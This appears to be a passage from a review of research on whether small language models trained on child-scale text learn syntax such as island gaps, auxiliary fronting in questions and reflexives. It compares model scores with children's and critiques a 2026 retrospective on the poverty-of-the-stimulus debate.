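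Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, welcome the method but dispute the conclusion. They note that the argument has always been weakened by the difficulty of measuring what the evidence supports, and that neural networks may provide a way to do so. They then look at harder cases. English allows a gap inside an island if there is another gap outside it, as in "Which article did you file without reading?". When "and" joins two verbs, either both must have a gap or neither may, so "Which article did you file and read the report?" is ungrammatical.

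Models trained on 9.6 million words from conversations with young children mostly failed these tests, on which guessing would score 50%. The transformer was right on 31% of the pairs with a gap in an island and 69% of the pairs joined by "and". An LSTM scored 49% and 21%, respectively. Wilcox and colleagues found that GPT-2 also had trouble with island gaps, so size alone does not remove the difficulty.

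Yedetore and colleagues had built those two models to study questions. They gave each model six versions of a question made from "The dog who has seen a boy did try". The correct version, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", moves the main clause's helping verb to the front. It was the second-rarest choice for both designs. The models most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?". Two of the six versions use only the structure of the sentence to pick the verb, and the models chose one of those about 27% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

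In the models' most common wrong answer, every pair of neighbouring words looks normal. The only error is that "has" at the start doesn't go with "try" at the end. The models may therefore have failed to connect two distant words rather than learned the wrong rule for forming questions.

A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. The researchers trained the models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 examples from conversations with children. On new examples of the same kind, the models nearly always began the question with the right word. They did worse on sentences like "A boy who is playing can try", where the first helping verb is the wrong one to move, and followed a rule based on word order more often than the correct rule. Their choices also varied with the verbs in the sentence, so some of what they learned was about particular words. Children make mistakes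 with such questions too, but typically by repeating the right verb, as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?".

### Answers to the argument

The models may have needed more text. Yedetore and colleagues trained theirs on about 8.5 million words, near the low end of the 10 to 33 million they estimate a three-year-old has heard. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on up to 100 million. The table compares their transformers with the children in earlier studies.

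| Pattern | Younger children (%) | Older children (%) | Model, 10 million words (%) | Model, 50 million (%) | Model, 100 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions ("Will the man who did read the book leave?") | 38 (ages 3 to 4½) | 80 (ages 4½ to 6) | 56 | 54 | 52 |
| Reflexives ("The boy said the girl likes herself") | 58 (ages 4 to 4½) | 89 (ages 6 to 6½) | 53 | 65 | 73 |

The children had to say the sentences or act them out, while the models only chose between two versions, so their scores are not directly comparable and the trends are more informative. Children improved greatly on both patterns within about two years. Models improved slowly on reflexives and not at all on questions, although the 100-million-word text contained direct examples and the smaller texts did not. The models' difficulty does not seem to come from having too little text of this kind.

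Another answer is that a different general learner might succeed. Yedetore and colleagues accept that their results can't exclude this, but they think it unlikely because LSTMs and transformers are the best general learners available for text and should have been able to detect clear evidence in the input. That reasoning depends on the assumption that learners who are good at predicting words are also good at everything a child does with sentences. A learner that also used intonation and meaning might find evidence that a word predictor misses in the same conversations.

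If children succeed because they have grammatical structure built in, then building some into a model should help. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of doing something like this, all with 10 million words:

- They first trained a model on strings of nested brackets, to accustom it to phrases inside phrases.
- They used software to label which words depend on which, and steered the model's attention to follow those links.
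- They made a model concentrate on nearby words at first and relaxed the restriction with each pass, to imitate a child's growing memory.

Steering attention improved general grammar scores most, followed by the growing memory. Gains on the disputed patterns were smaller and less consistent. The steered model did better on questions and reflexives, while brackets combined with a growing memory helped with islands. Neither plain learning from text nor the structure that the researchers added matched children's efficiency, so both sides still have something to explain. However, the researchers tested only three designs with fixed settings, and other versions might work better.

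### A review of the whole approach

In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (September 2026), Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon asked what research of this kind can show about children. They compared the training text, model design, number of passes and tests in nine studies and competition rounds since 2021, then set the best models' scores side by side. They ran no experiments, and they take no position on whether grammar is inborn.

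Bazin and colleagues count a score near 90% as human-level, which roughly matches how often an individual person picks the intended sentence on BLiMP. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer reached that level consistently. They also found that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. Ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's BLiMP score by only about five points, and models that did badly on a pattern at 10 million words usually still did badly at 100 million. The higher scores of masked models complicate the comparison with children, because children learn to produce sentences and a purely masked model can't.

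They conclude that psychologists and philosophers who cite small models as a refutation of Chomsky go beyond the evidence. The results so far don't show whether a learner can acquire grammar without language-specific biases.

Bazin and colleagues distinguish two uses of models that researchers often confuse. A model used as a proof of concept only has to succeed under conditions no easier than a child's, while one used to reverse-engineer the child also has to respond to its conditions as a child would. They argue that the evidence casts doubt on the second use. If small models learned like children, they reason, more realistic text should make some difference to the models' scores, but its effects are small and inconsistent.

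That argument is weaker than the rest of their case. Researchers disagree about how much speech to children helps them learn, as Bazin and colleagues acknowledge, so it isn't clear what difference to expect from a good model. The studies also differ in design and number of parameters, not just in training text, which could hide an effect. The review also mistakenly lists identical Zorro scores of 61% for models trained on speech to children and on Wikipedia, but Padovani and colleagues reported 76% and 69%.

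The 90% standard should also be interpreted with care. GPT-BERT comes within about three points of individual people on BLiMP, but the distance from human performance is much larger on the questions and island gaps that the poverty of the stimulus argument is about.

Bazin and colleagues recommend that computer scientists, linguists, psychologists and philosophers work together more closely and combine models with experiments on children. They want researchers to state assumptions that now go undiscussed, such as what counts as realistic text and whether repeated passes over it resemble memory. They also suggest looking inside the models for grammatical structure, since a score doesn't show how a model reached it. The review offers no technical solutions and doesn't cover meaning or tests of particular constructions. Human-scale models can currently provide at most a proof of concept for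 learning "let alone" and similar phrases, and only for their form.
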